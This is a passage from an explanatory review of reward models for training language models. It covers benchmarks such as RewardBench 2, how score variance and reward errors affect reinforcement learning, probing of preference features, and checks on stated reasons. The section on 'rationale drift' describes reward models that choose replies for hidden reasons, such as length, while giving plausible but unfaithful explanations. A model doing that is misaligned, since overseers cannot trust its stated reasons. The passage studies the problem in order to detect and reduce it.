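where σ is the logistic function. The first factor is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly, as it should be. But the second is small when the replies look similar to the network. Suppose the model gets two pairs equally wrong, with a gap of −1. If the features are 10 apart in one pair and 0.5 apart in the other, the updates are 7.3 and 0.37. The model therefore learns slowly from a pair of computer programs that differ only in one decisive bug. Dividing each update by the distance between the features raised accuracy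 on a set of reasoning comparisons by more than 5% in some tests. The training data were the same, so the old models had failed to use evidence that was already there.

### What accuracy predicts

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark, then use the chosen model in one of two main ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, developers use the reward model's scores to train the language model.

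Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct reply out of four. About 70% of the prompts are previously unused questions from real users, so they don't overlap with the tests of the finished language models. Malik and colleagues report that benchmark scores correlate strongly with the results of best-of-N selection. For reinforcement learning, the scores were helpful but insufficient. Results could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different lineages of language models, even when the reward model scored high.

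Best-of-N selection demands less of a learned reward than reinforcement learning does, because it uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Best-of-N also stays closer to the original policy. With 16 replies, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that policy is at most 1.84. Reinforcement learning can move much further and produce replies that look nothing like those in a benchmark.

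One part of RewardBench 2 examines the gaps between scores. If someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally correct and "brown" is wrong. A reward model that scores red 5, green 4 and brown 3.5 ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but the gap between red and green is larger than the gap between green and brown. The benchmark penalises this because a policy trained on such scores would gain more reward by switching from green to red than from brown to green.

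The gaps also affect how fast a policy learns. Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher if its scores hardly vary among the replies that the policy writes. We can see why in a simple case where training adjusts a separate number for each reply's probability. If π(y) is the probability of reply y, r(y) its score and V the average score, the average rises at the rate

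sum over y of π(y)² · (r(y) − V)².

Since π(y)² is never larger than π(y), this rate is at most the variance of the scores. For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three replies.

| Reply | True reward | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Good | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |

The less accurate model ranks the poor reply above the fair one, but training on it initially raises the true reward 45 times as fast as training on the accurate model. Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 would fix the slow learning in this example, but a single multiplier wouldn't be enough if the scores varied widely for some prompts and only slightly for others. The variance of the scores also depends on which replies the policy writes, so the same reward model can improve one policy quickly and another slowly.

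In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that some mistakes in a reward can speed up learning. In the simple case above, training raises the number for each reply at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a policy writes a bad reply (true reward 0) 39% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 60% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.37, so the number for the mediocre reply grows at a rate of 0.138 and the number for the excellent one at 0.006. The excellent reply therefore becomes even rarer at first. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre reply a 0, the average falls to 0.01, and only the excellent reply's number grows.

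Shang and colleagues show that learning can stall near a mediocre reply for arbitrarily long, and that errors on very unlikely replies do little harm over a limited period of training. The second result is consistent with the theorem about rare errors and regret because the theorem concerns the best policy under the learned reward, and training may stop long before it finds that policy. Their proofs assume a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exact calculations of how to improve it. In experiments with three families of language models, accuracy measures that accounted for the harm of each mistake usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

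A benchmark can also leave out the preferences that matter to a particular person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of replies to questions from individual users. One reply in each pair met the user's requirements, and the other was written to ignore them. Human raters scored how well the replies met those requirements, giving the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The best reward model chose the right reply at most 75.9% of the time in any of the three subject areas.

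But in the main test, most reward models received no information about the user. If two people with opposite requirements had asked the same question, such a model would have been wrong about one of them. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance results to an overlap between personal requirements and what people generally want. The replies that ignored the user's requirements also had somewhat lower ratings for general quality (for helpfulness in questions about society and culture, 4.30 against 4.97), so the benchmark partly measures general quality. Ma and colleagues still report that its scores predict the results of best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning better than earlier benchmarks do.

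The studies seem to disagree about how much accuracy is worth.

| Study | Measure | Reported link with later results |
|---|---|---|
| Tien and colleagues | Accuracy on robot behaviour | Poor for reinforcement learning |
| Malik and colleagues | Picking the best of four replies | Strong for best-of-N, helpful for reinforcement learning if the lineages match |
| Shang and colleagues | Accuracy adjusted for harm | Usually better than ordinary accuracy for reinforcement learning, sometimes weak |
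| Ma and colleagues | Accuracy on personal requirements | Better than earlier benchmarks for both uses |

Some of the disagreement comes from the prompts and standards. Ma and colleagues judged the finished systems by the same kind of personal requirements as the benchmark, which makes a high correlation more likely. Malik and colleagues kept their prompts separate from the later tests, so their correlation for best-of-N is harder to explain this way. The choice of reward models matters too. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100, and a test that separates very weak models from strong ones may not distinguish between Eisenstein's 25, whose accuracies were nearly the same.

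The policy and its lineage explain more. A benchmark has a fixed set of replies, but the variance of a reward model's scores and the harm from each of its mistakes depend on the replies a particular policy is likely to write. Policies from different lineages can write different replies to the same prompt, so one accuracy score cannot predict how a reward model will work with all of them. Developers could get a more relevant estimate by asking people to compare replies from the policy to be trained, and repeating this as the policy changes.

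### Probing for separate preferences

Accuracy on comparisons also doesn't show why a reward model prefers one reply to another. If the better reply is both more correct and shorter, the model might have preferred it for either reason. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, looked for six qualities in reward models' internal features: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They kept each reward model fixed and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict people's ratings of each quality from the features.

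For some reward models, probe accuracy was uneven across attributes. For UltraRM-13B, the probe predicted helpfulness with 74.5% accuracy but harmlessness with only 54.5%. Guessing would give about 50% if the two labels were equally common. For a Llama 2 chat model of the same size that hadn't been trained as a reward model, the probe's accuracy on harmlessness was 78.1%. Huo and colleagues also report that probe accuracy correlates strongly with the results of reinforcement learning.

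However, a probe shows only that the features contain some information. Suppose a model has one feature for correctness and another for verbosity, and calculates its score as

score = 1 · correctness + 0 · verbosity.

A probe would detect verbosity perfectly, even though verbosity has no effect on the score. Much of the information may also come from the original language model, since the probe averaged 75.2% on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before reward training and 79.6% on the best reward model of that size. Probes on five reward models scored exactly 90.9% for complexity, possibly because they always predicted the more common label.

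Huo and colleagues also measure how close a reply's features are to those of typical replies with a high or low rating for each quality. They treat a short distance as a sign that the reward model relies on that quality. Using these distances to judge how much to trust the scores improved a language model's win rate by 5.2 percentage points in one test. But the distances don't establish what affects the score, for the same reason that a probe doesn't. A more direct test would be to make a reply longer without changing its content and check whether its score changes.

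### Checking the stated reasons

Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing a reply. These reasons may look sensible even when the choice depends on something else. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this rationale drift and describe how it can happen when training rewards only correct choices. If people often prefer longer replies, a model can learn to choose the longer one and give a plausible explanation for the choice.

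Their own model first lists the differences between two replies and marks which ones matter. It then turns those into criteria, judges both replies by each criterion and makes a choice. During training, another model compares its stated differences and criteria with a list of reference reasons. The training reward is

(1 if the choice is correct, otherwise 0) · (total quality of the matches / number of reference reasons).

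For example, if there are three reference reasons and the model's statements match one completely and another halfway, a correct choice earns 0.5. A wrong choice earns nothing, however good the model's reasons are. Each statement can count towards only one reference reason, and the comparison ignores statements beyond a fixed number, so the model gains nothing by being vague or listing every difference it can find.

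The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 81.1% across two benchmarks, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It did best on comparisons designed to mislead models that favour a particular style. On the original RewardBench alone, it scored 86.1%, while a model that produces only a score reached 90.4%.

The reference reasons come from a large language model, and the researchers keep them only if they lead to the same choice as the dataset's label. If the model being tested gives matching reasons, that is evidence that it agrees with the language model's explanation, which may differ from the annotator's. A match also doesn't show that the stated reasons caused the tested model's choice. To test that, an experimenter could correct a factual error that the tested model cites and see whether its choice changes.

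The criteria also depend on the pair of replies, so the choices can form a cycle, like those of the buyer who compared cars by speed, safety and beauty. Checking each explanation separately would not reveal the cycle, because each reason could be a good one for that pair.
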